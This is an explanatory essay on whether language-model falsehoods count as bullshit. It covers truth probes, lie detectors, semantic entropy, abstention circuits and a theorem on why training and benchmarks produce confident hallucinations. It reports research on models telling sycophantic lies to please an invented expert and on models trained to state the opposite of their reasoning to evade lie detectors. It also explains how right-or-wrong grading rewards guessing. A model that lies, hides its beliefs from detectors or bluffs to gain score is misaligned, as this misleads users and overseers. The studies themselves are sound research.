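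In a longer article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge distinguishes several philosophical accounts of function, drawing on Larry Wright and on Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. The choice of account matters because Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech. For Wright, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Houkes and Vermaas tie an artefact's function to a plan for using it, which designers typically work out and pass on to users.

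If function depends on the designers' plan, what developers publish about their aims is relevant evidence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, includes being truthful and conveying no more or less confidence than is warranted. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, has rules against lying and in favour of expressing uncertainty. Companies have an interest in appearing trustworthy, so these documents do not settle what the companies prioritise. Still, the documents make it hard to argue that the plan is only to produce convincing text. If the plan includes truthfulness, a false answer is a malfunction, like a clock stopping, which is the description that Hicks, Humphries and Slater rejected.

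Applying Wright's account means asking what training selected. If raters preferred confident answers, as DeVilling argues, then sounding confident helps explain why the model writes as it does, whatever the constitution or the Model Spec contains. But where developers reward only answers that a program has verified, correctness explains which ways of answering training strengthened or weakened. The same model can therefore have acquired one habit because it produces correct sums and another because it pleases readers.

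### A proof and its checker

Mathematics provides the clearest test. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the community that maintains Lean certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

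On an output-based account, this proof is not bullshit, because it did exactly what the inquiry required. Anyone who holds that everything a language model produces is bullshit, even the true parts, must also call Claude's contribution to this proof bullshit.

Lean rejects an invalid step wherever it comes from, so mathematicians can accept the proof without trusting Claude. A defender of the charge can therefore reply that the concern for truth lay in the checker. But a checker only accepts or rejects what it receives, and a program whose output had no connection with validity would practically never produce millions of lines that pass. If developers use a checker's verdicts as rewards in training, those verdicts also change the model's parameters and influence its later answers, even when no checker is running.

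The reply also implies that a language model could have a concern for truth. Lean has no mind, so if a concern for truth can lie in Lean, it depends on what a system does and what people built it to do.

None of this automatically applies to other subjects. Lean verifies that a conclusion follows from its axioms, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. No comparable program can check a biography, or check whether Amanda Guinzburg's essay is "stunning".

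### An attempt to measure bullshit in prose

If bullshit is a property of text, software might be able to detect it. Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tried this in *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT* (2024). They argue that chatbots usually produce bullshit but don't necessarily do so, since developers can connect them to a calculator or a trusted source. They borrow Wittgenstein's idea of a language game, a way of using words that belongs to a particular social activity, and treat bullshit as one such game that leaves recognisable traces.

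They collected 1,000 articles from the journal *Nature*, then gave ChatGPT the articles' titles and the journal's instructions to authors and had it write 1,000 imitations, which included invented data. They trained two classifiers to tell the sets apart, one using the frequency of distinctive words and the other using words in context. Both were 100% accurate. The researchers combined the classifiers' confidence scores into a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores for texts more like ChatGPT's imitations and less like *Nature*.

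They then scored texts written by neither scientists nor, as far as they knew, ChatGPT. Forty-five British election manifestos from 1945 to 2005 averaged 49.36, and 45 transcripts of everyday speech averaged 9.40. The team also compared 50 texts associated with what the anthropologist David Graeber called bullshit jobs, which even the people doing them cannot justify, with 50 associated with other work. The first group averaged 52.47 and the second 28.87. Corporate biographies of chief executives scored 54.96, against 13.28 for historical biographies of engineers.

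These differences are large, but it is doubtful that they measure bullshit. All the bullshit in the training set came from ChatGPT and all the good prose from *Nature*, so the classifiers could have learned to detect ChatGPT's style rather than its disregard for facts. A set of accurate ChatGPT articles would have helped separate the two. The political comparison also sets polished writing against transcribed speech, which differ in many ways besides honesty.

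One control group shows the problem. Its texts came from whistleblowers, public health educators and human rights services, which the researchers chose because these organisations report the truth against opposition. They averaged 40.22, close to the 42.50 for a group that included complaints policies and model business apologies. The overall scores of 52 and 29 are also inconsistent with the averages for the five types of job, which imply about 46 and 26, given that each type contributed ten texts to each side. Trevisan and colleagues concede that their detector finds some language game without establishing which, although they regard the pattern across politics and work as compelling evidence that it is bullshit.

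No measure of style alone could settle the matter. A false birthday and a true one look the same on the page.

### Careless speech and botshit

Other writers have proposed different names for the problem, and the choice of name affects who is expected to fix it. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) use "careless speech" to mean plausible, helpful and confident answers that contain factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They worry less about any single error than about many subtle ones, which could gradually degrade shared knowledge and make it more uniform. They describe Frankfurt's bullshitter as wanting to manipulate his audience, a desire that carelessness doesn't require. In law, carelessness usually raises the question of who owed a duty of care.

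They propose giving providers a legal duty to reduce careless speech and to bring models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. According to the University of Oxford (2024), this would include being open about training data and the limits of models, explaining how developers fine-tune them, and building fact checking and confidence scores into the output.

The term "botshit" places more responsibility on users. *Beware of Botshit* (2024), by Timothy Hannigan, Ian McCarthy and André Spicer, defines it as false chatbot output that people use uncritically in their work. The paper advises organisations to consider how much the truth of an answer matters for a task and how easily someone can verify it. On this view, Wyatt's list of invented articles becomes botshit when the philosopher puts it in a bibliography. For Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, the problem starts earlier,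 when ChatGPT presents the list as fact.

Routledge thinks the word "bullshit" does harm in universities because it encourages bans and detection tools that he expects to fail. He cites a 2025 survey in which 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% a year earlier. He would rather teach students to recognise particular faults, and suggests calling confident but baseless explanation "botsplaining" and flattery "botlicking".

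The right remedy depends largely on who can find the error. A careful user can discover in minutes that five articles do not exist. A slight slant repeated across millions of answers is different, because no single user can detect it but a provider can test for it, so the case for a duty on providers is stronger there. The democratic part of the proposal is harder to apply. An open process could decide which sources a model should rely on when experts disagree, but the chosen sources could still be wrong.

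## What models register internally about truth and their own ignorance

Fisher's definition of mindless bullshitting depends on whether a system assesses its content before issuing it, and it could do this without a search engine. A language model performs billions of calculations before each token. Some of them might distinguish true statements from false ones, or questions the model can answer from questions it cannot. If so, some of the model's falsehoods result from a failure to use information it already has.

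### Grading its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic's models grade their own answers. After a model answered a question, the researchers put the question and answer into a new prompt, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)". Answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general, and the difference was greater for larger models. But unless the prompt included a few worked examples, the scores bunched around 50%.

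They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, scored 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion test. Adding that kind of task to the training raised the story-completion score to 0.853.

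Two findings suggest that the predictor learned more than which questions are hard for everyone. The predicted chance of success rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question. Also, when two models had similar ability but different training data, each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's.

### How a probe works

Self-grading still relies on what the model writes. As Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, a model that is asked about its beliefs probably does not inspect its own workings, and only has to reply in a way that fits its training. Probes avoid this problem by reading the network directly. Researchers train and test one as follows:

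1. They collect statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and label each one true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record its activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each of 32 layers produces 4,096 such numbers for every token. Researchers usually take those for the last token, because only there can the calculation draw on the whole sentence.
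3. They train a small classifier to predict the labels from these numbers alone. The classifier never receives the text, and the model's own parameters do not change.
4. They test the classifier on statements they had held back, and then on statements of other kinds.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses the simplest version, a linear probe. It computes p = σ(w·h), where h is the list of activations after subtracting their average, w is a list of learned weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the weighted sum w·h into a probability. The weights define a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers call this a truth direction because the probe gives a statement a higher probability of being true the further its activations lie in that direction.

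Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an influential early probe in 2023. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained a small neural network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning the subject matter. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, accuracy on the six topics ranged from 69% to 88%. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then presented evidence that a linear probe is enough, and that its direction also works across different topics and sentence structures.

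### What else a probe might detect

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested their rebuilt probes on negated statements. The probes had correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about science, but on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than chance. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had detected something that matched truth in the original training statements but not in negated ones.

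Their other objection would apply even to a probe that passed this test. To train a probe, researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and such statements tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify and acceptable to say, as well as true. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" or "asserted in textbooks" would score as well as one that detected truth. For example, Azaria and Mitchell labelled as true the statement that humans have five senses, which is common in textbooks but not clearly correct. Adding more data does not solve the problem, because people disagree about how to label the statements that would separate truth from common opinion.

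A model that registered only what people usually say would be indifferent to truth, as critics charge, no matter how accurate it was about cities and chemical elements.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The problem with negation now looks less serious. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) attributed the failure to the model rather than the probe, after testing models from Llama 2 7B to the much more capable Llama 3.1 70B. Poulis and colleagues report that it found truth directions carry over well to simple logical variations of a statement, but less well to harder question-answering tests. In their own experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities got the negated ones almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but classified them well from the middle layers on. Depth cannot be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann saw the failure even in the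 last layers of their model. The greater ability of newer models probably matters too.

Probes still have trouble with statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on these sentences reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the five-city lists. Probes had similar trouble with arithmetic involving two or three operations. The models were small (2 to 9 billion parameters). A person also has to work out whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, and a model that has not done the calculation may have no internal signal of whether the statement is true.

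More troublingly, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes' scores fell steadily as statements became less like ordinary training text. The researchers added typing errors to the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them into the word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*. On the simplest set of statements, the scores started at 0.96 or higher. The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, so the fault lay in the model's activations. The scores also fell for questions the model had answered correctly in a standard test.

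Researchers have also disagreed about whether there is one truth direction or many. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that directions learned from different tasks mostly point different ways and transfer poorly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that general and specialised directions both exist. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five types of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four.

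The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked again on behalf of an invented expert who favoured a different answer, and counted it as a lie if the model switched. A probe trained on every kind of example at once did detect these lies, so the information was present in the model, but a probe needed examples of such lies to find it. Post-training seems to have made the lies harder to detect. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the model and 0.62 in the chat version.

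Role-play causes similar failures. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on 8,916 of the answers. Many failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character, which suggests that some were responding to the role rather than the falsehood. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed.

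Together, the tests support the claim that models register whether simple, familiar statements in ordinary wording are true, and that by the middle layers this signal reflects more than the sentence's grammar. But nobody has a probe that shows what a model "really believes" about an arbitrary statement.

### Semantic entropy

Researchers can also measure a model's uncertainty from its repeated answers to the same question, without access to its internals. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues defined confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and proposed semantic entropy as a measure of that arbitrariness.

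The method asks the model the same question several times, say ten, at a temperature that lets the answers vary. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one. Grouping is necessary because the model may phrase the same answer in ten ways. Finally, the method computes the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

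Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their contributions are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, so the entropy is about 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy is 0 if all ten agree, because the single group has a share of 1, and it rises to ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differ. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday give ln 3, or about 1.10, the maximum for three answers.

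Semantic entropy cannot detect consistent errors. A model that repeats a popular misconception ten times scores 0, the same as a model that gives the correct answer ten times. A low score means the answer is stable, and whether it is true depends on where the model got it.

A signal that needs less computation also misses confident errors. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) trained models to abstain using the average log-probability that a model gave to the tokens of a single answer, without telling it which answers were correct. In six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this signal separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. But on 36% of all questions, the model was wrong and too confident for the signal to flag it.

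Confident errors of this kind fit Frankfurt's concept of bullshit poorly. When a model gives the same wrong date every time with high probability, there is no sign of uncertainty that it could have reported, and the error resembles an honest mistake. Answers like DeepSeek-V3's birthdays are better candidates, because the model stated them without hedging although its probabilities were spread over many dates.

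### Circuits for answering and abstaining

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. A pathway that leads to "can't answer" is active by default. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that respond to known entities suppress this pathway and the model answers. When the name is invented, such as Michael Batkin, the pathway stays active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially switched on the known-entity features, the model claimed that Batkin played chess. On this account, some hallucinations occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model doesn't know the fact the user wants.

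Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a mechanism in ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that had no definite answer, asked about a passage that did not contain the answer, or needed several documents, one of which they had removed. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its highest raw score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest for a token that would begin an admission such as "Don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

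This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Semantic entropy, which was not designed for this task, averaged between 0.42 and 0.60 depending on the model. Ten replies of "I don't know" have an entropy of 0, as do ten answers with the same meaning.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that affect whether a model answers or abstains. They attached an adjustable gate to each part and trained the gates to favour answering on answerable questions and abstaining on the others. They then pushed all the gates towards closing, and separately towards opening, and noted which ones resisted. About 5% of the parts mattered in a typical model. Those that promote answering tended to lie in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, so the latter often acted too late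 to reverse a decision to answer.

Interventions partly confirmed this. Amplifying the abstention parts up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers. However, removing the parts that promote answering made the models answer more often: 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts also carry information about whether a question is answerable. It is therefore too simple to describe the models as having strong parts that promote answering and weak parts that promote abstention.

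The study's most useful result on indifference comes from a small classifier that reads the circuit's parts separately. It decided correctly whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than the model's own margin did, and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models contained better information about which questions they could answer than their behaviour reflected. The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which include most everyday factual errors.

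### Concepts that do not exist

Changing the wording of a question can have the same effect without any intervention in the network. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains 62,411 plausible names for things that do not exist, made by recombining parts of real names. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and one invented conference was called "Methods in Intelligent Human". The researchers discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what its name meant, and when and where it originated or took place, and counted any reply that did not abstain as a hallucination.

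Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters went wrong on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of those about meaning. Asked where the "Delta Air train crash" had happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and supplied another name for the disaster. The gap also appears in newer commercial models and in models trained to reason, as these rates for a subset of invented terms show:

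| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what the term means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |

The average rates imply that in at least 17% of cases (33.4 minus 16.2), a model explained what a term meant but would not affirm that the thing existed when asked directly. One interpretation is that the model registers that the term is unfamiliar but doesn't use this information when the question assumes the term is real. That would fit the circuit evidence, in which a signal is present but is outweighed.

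A more skeptical interpretation is that the question "Does X actually exist?" is itself a hint. People seldom ask it about ordinary things, so a model could answer "no" because of the wording, without registering anything about the term. Jung and Gonen's comparison with real concepts gives this some support, since the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones. But most of the models abstained much more often on invented concepts than on common real ones, so the wording cannot fully explain the results.

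The benchmark tests models without web search, although Jung and Gonen found that search often helps models abstain. The benchmark is relevant to ordinary use when people ask about rare but real concepts, for which a search may return little. Across models and question types, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated strongly with those for rare concepts (0.78) and only weakly with those for common ones (0.31).

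### Registering truth and caring about it

Some critics hold that a system that predicts the next word cannot be tracking truth at all. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that an investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies, because she needs accurate ones to make money. Similarly, distinguishing true from false may help a model predict text, and experiments can test whether a model makes that distinction. The experiments on simple facts support their argument, and they undercut the inference from "designed to produce convincing text" to "insensitive to truth".

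The investor example also shows that one can register truth without caring about it. If false beliefs made her more money, she would have no reason to mind having them. A model that registered a statement as false and asserted it anyway would be closer to Frankfurt's liar than to his bullshitter, at least if it had beliefs and intentions.

To count as the model's own representation of truth, an internal signal must also affect what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the signal must carry information about truth, the system must use the signal in its task, and the signal must be capable of being wrong. They illustrate the second condition with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Anyone who reverses his tips will forecast well, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because he trades on the original tips.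 Similarly, a probe might extract accurate verdicts that don't affect what the model writes.

The evidence on whether these signals affect models' output is mixed. When Ying and colleagues adjusted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along truth directions specific to one kind of statement, the probability of correct answers relative to decoys rose by only about 5%. Adjusting them along the most general direction lowered it slightly. The signals for abstaining have larger effects, as the amplification experiments showed.

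Probes cannot settle whether a model cares about truth as a person does, but they can help test for a weaker kind of concern, which is whether the model's claims match what it registers internally even when something such as a user's stated opinion or a question's false premise favors a different answer. The Bullshit Index is an attempt to measure how closely they match. Current models often fail this test when they give sycophantic answers or respond to invented terms, in cases where the network contains at least some of the relevant information.

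## Why training and grading produce confident falsehoods

Models often give an answer even when they register that they lack one. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, explain this in two steps. Pretraining produces a model that gets some facts wrong even if every sentence in its training text is true. Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when asked about those facts, but the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for that answer. The claim about pretraining is a theorem, while the one about tests is an argument about incentives that needs experiments to support it.

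### Producing statements and judging them

The theorem relates a model's errors in producing statements to its errors in judging them. Take a set of plausible statements, such as claims about birthdays, and divide it into the valid statements V and the errors E. A base model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the statements in E. Kalai and colleagues then use the same model as a classifier:

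1. Half of the test items are valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text. The other half are errors, each as likely as any other.
2. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Otherwise it rejects the statement.
3. The share of items that the classifier gets wrong is err_iiv (the letters stand for "is it valid").

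If the training text contains no errors, every base model satisfies

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, so it is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the share of the training text made up of statements the classifier accepts and the total probability the model gives those statements.

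The proof shows where the factor of 2 comes from. The classifier accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model produces an accepted one at least twice as often as it appears in the test. Suppose the classifier also rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. If δ is near zero, the model also gives about 30% of its probability to statements that the classifier rejects. Each valid statement among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together account for at most |V|/|E|, and false statements must account for the rest of the 30%.

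The bound can be tight, as in the case of a single unknown birthday. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. The classifier accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

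### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model can avoid the errors the bound predicts if δ is large. For example, if the training text always gives a date and the model always answers "I don't know", δ is 1 and the formula no longer implies any errors. However, pretraining discourages a large δ.

Suppose the accepted statements make up 90% of the training text, but the model gives them only 80% of its probability. Developers could multiply the probabilities of those statements by a number slightly above 1, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. This would reduce the cross-entropy that pretraining minimises, and Kalai and colleagues show that the initial rate of improvement equals δ, here 0.1. A model with a large δ can therefore still be improved easily, provided the network is flexible enough to represent the change.

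A small δ is a weak form of calibration. It concerns a single probability threshold, and a model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything. Still, OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 fit the argument. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and its calibration worsened after reinforcement learning.

The theorem helps explain why the errors sound confident. People who write down someone's birthday usually know it, and people who don't know it seldom say so in writing. A model fitted to such text learns to supply dates about as often as the text does, whether or not it has the information.

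### Facts that appear only once

How often the classifier fails depends on the type of fact. Spelling follows patterns, and large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave brackets unmatched, as Kalai and colleagues note in OpenAI's summary of the paper. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model must have read each one to know it.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already proved a bound for such arbitrary facts in 2024. It builds on a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating the chance that the next observation will be something new. The estimate is the share of observations so far that were of something seen only once. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

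The corresponding figure for training data is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data divided by the total number of training examples, N. Suppose ten examples give Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice, and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, even though half of the four people are singletons. The rate estimates how often the model will face a question about someone who never appeared in the data. A model could memorise every birthday in the data, including those that appear only once, and the bound would still apply because of the people who are missing.

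The 2024 result did not include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". The 2025 version includes both. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The formula gives somewhat less. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ near zero, the term 2/364 subtracts about 0.5 percentage points. For 100 million training examples, the term with N subtracts another 1.5, which leaves a bound of about 18%. For one million examples, that term is 11.8 points and the bound is only about 8%. For 100,000 the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing.

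The term with N is a generous allowance for chance in the sample. It does not mean that a smaller dataset makes a model more accurate. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the data and spreads its guesses evenly over the rest. For 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so nobody could raise the 18% bound by much.

The theorem's error rate applies when questions come up as often as they do in the training text. Someone who asks mainly about Einstein will see fewer errors than the bound suggests, and a genealogist will probably see more. The theorem also assumes that the training text is entirely true and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher without those assumptions.

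### A test with controlled data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these relationships on data whose repetitions they could control. They first trained simple models to predict each item in a film record from the item before it. Each of the 10,000 records named an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. This share could stay below the singleton rate because miscalibration, which the formula subtracts, also increased.

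They then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies. In one experiment, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they trained T5-Small normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each. Calibration worsened, as they intended, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. They argue that repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts in its training data, so it less often generates statements in the range where it can't distinguish true from false. Its accuracy on direct questions about people in the data stayed about the same, but would have kept improving without the repetition.

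In two versions of GPT-2, whose basic design is closer to that of current assistants, repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination by 8 to 10%, but repeating them late increased it. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might mention the repeated facts too often.

These experiments support the theorem's main relationships, but only for small models and formulaic text. The published paper lists two reviewers, "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", whose initials and institutions match those of the two people who proved the 2024 theorem. A replication by researchers with no connection to the theory would strengthen the evidence.

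### Other causes of error

Some errors occur because the model is a poor fit for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model treats them identically and must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

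Letter counting is a more recent case. The word DEEPSEEK contains one D, but when asked how many it has, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with answers as high as 7. Models receive the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. The information needed to count the letters was still available, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got the right answer with a better procedure, spelling out the word and checking each letter.

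The answers to other questions are too hard to compute. A model cannot be expected to decrypt a strongly encrypted message without the key, but it can still give the truthful answer "I don't know." Unusual questions can also cause errors when they resemble common ones. Someone who asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may get an answer that fits a different question.

Finally, training text contains falsehoods, and models repeat them. This can produce the confident, consistent errors that semantic entropy misses. Post-training has reduced some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

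### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a broader claim, that no language model of any design can completely avoid hallucination. They treat a model as a computable function that turns one string into another. They treat the truth as a function f that gives each question exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates with respect to f if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of training. The proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than natural numbers:

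1. List all models of a certain type, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on.
2. List all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Define the truth so that the correct answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on down the list.
4. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

If the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model answers infinitely many questions wrong.

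For any model, the proof constructs a possible set of correct answers that the model would get wrong, but it does not show that the actual correct answers are like that. Xu and colleagues connect the two cases by describing their formal world as part of the real one. This is not enough, because a calculator would also fail in a world with different arithmetic, and that is no reason to distrust it in ours.

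Their examples of real problems are more convincing. No program can determine, for every pair of formulas in first-order logic, whether one follows from the other. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will ever finish. Any system that answers yes or no every time must be wrong in infinitely many cases. They also argue that a model of limited size cannot store an unlimited number of facts that follow no pattern.

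These arguments establish that every model lacks some answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a model need not state falsehoods as a result. A system built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer whatever these covered and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for base models. More precisely, their theorem shows that calibrated models must make errors, and post-training can make a model depart from the training text by abstaining.

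Xu and colleagues concede much of this. They write that "If an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate", and that their general theorem does not apply to a model that gets information from outside sources. Their claim covers models that learn only from examples and eventually answer a question outside those examples. Even if such a model is wrong infinitely often, users might rarely notice, because almost nobody might ask the questions it gets wrong. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in reply to the inevitability claim in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

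However, abstaining limits what a model can say. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and by Alkis Kalavasis and others, on a trade-off between validity and breadth. For many kinds of language, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The database with a calculator never states a falsehood, but it would be useless for most of what people ask a chatbot.

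### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know," which always scores zero. For example, a model that guesses a person's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

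Suppose two models can correctly answer the same 60 questions on a 100-question test. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 10 right, and scores 70, but also gives 30 false answers. A developer who chose by score would release the second model.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine test scientific knowledge (GPQA, MMLU-Pro), mathematics (MATH, Omni-MATH), reasoning (BBH, MuSR), following instructions (IFEval), software repair (SWE-bench) and a wide range of subjects (Humanity's Last Exam). In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, but the rubric suggests that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with some invented facts. Several of the ten benchmarks also use a language model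 as grader, which may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

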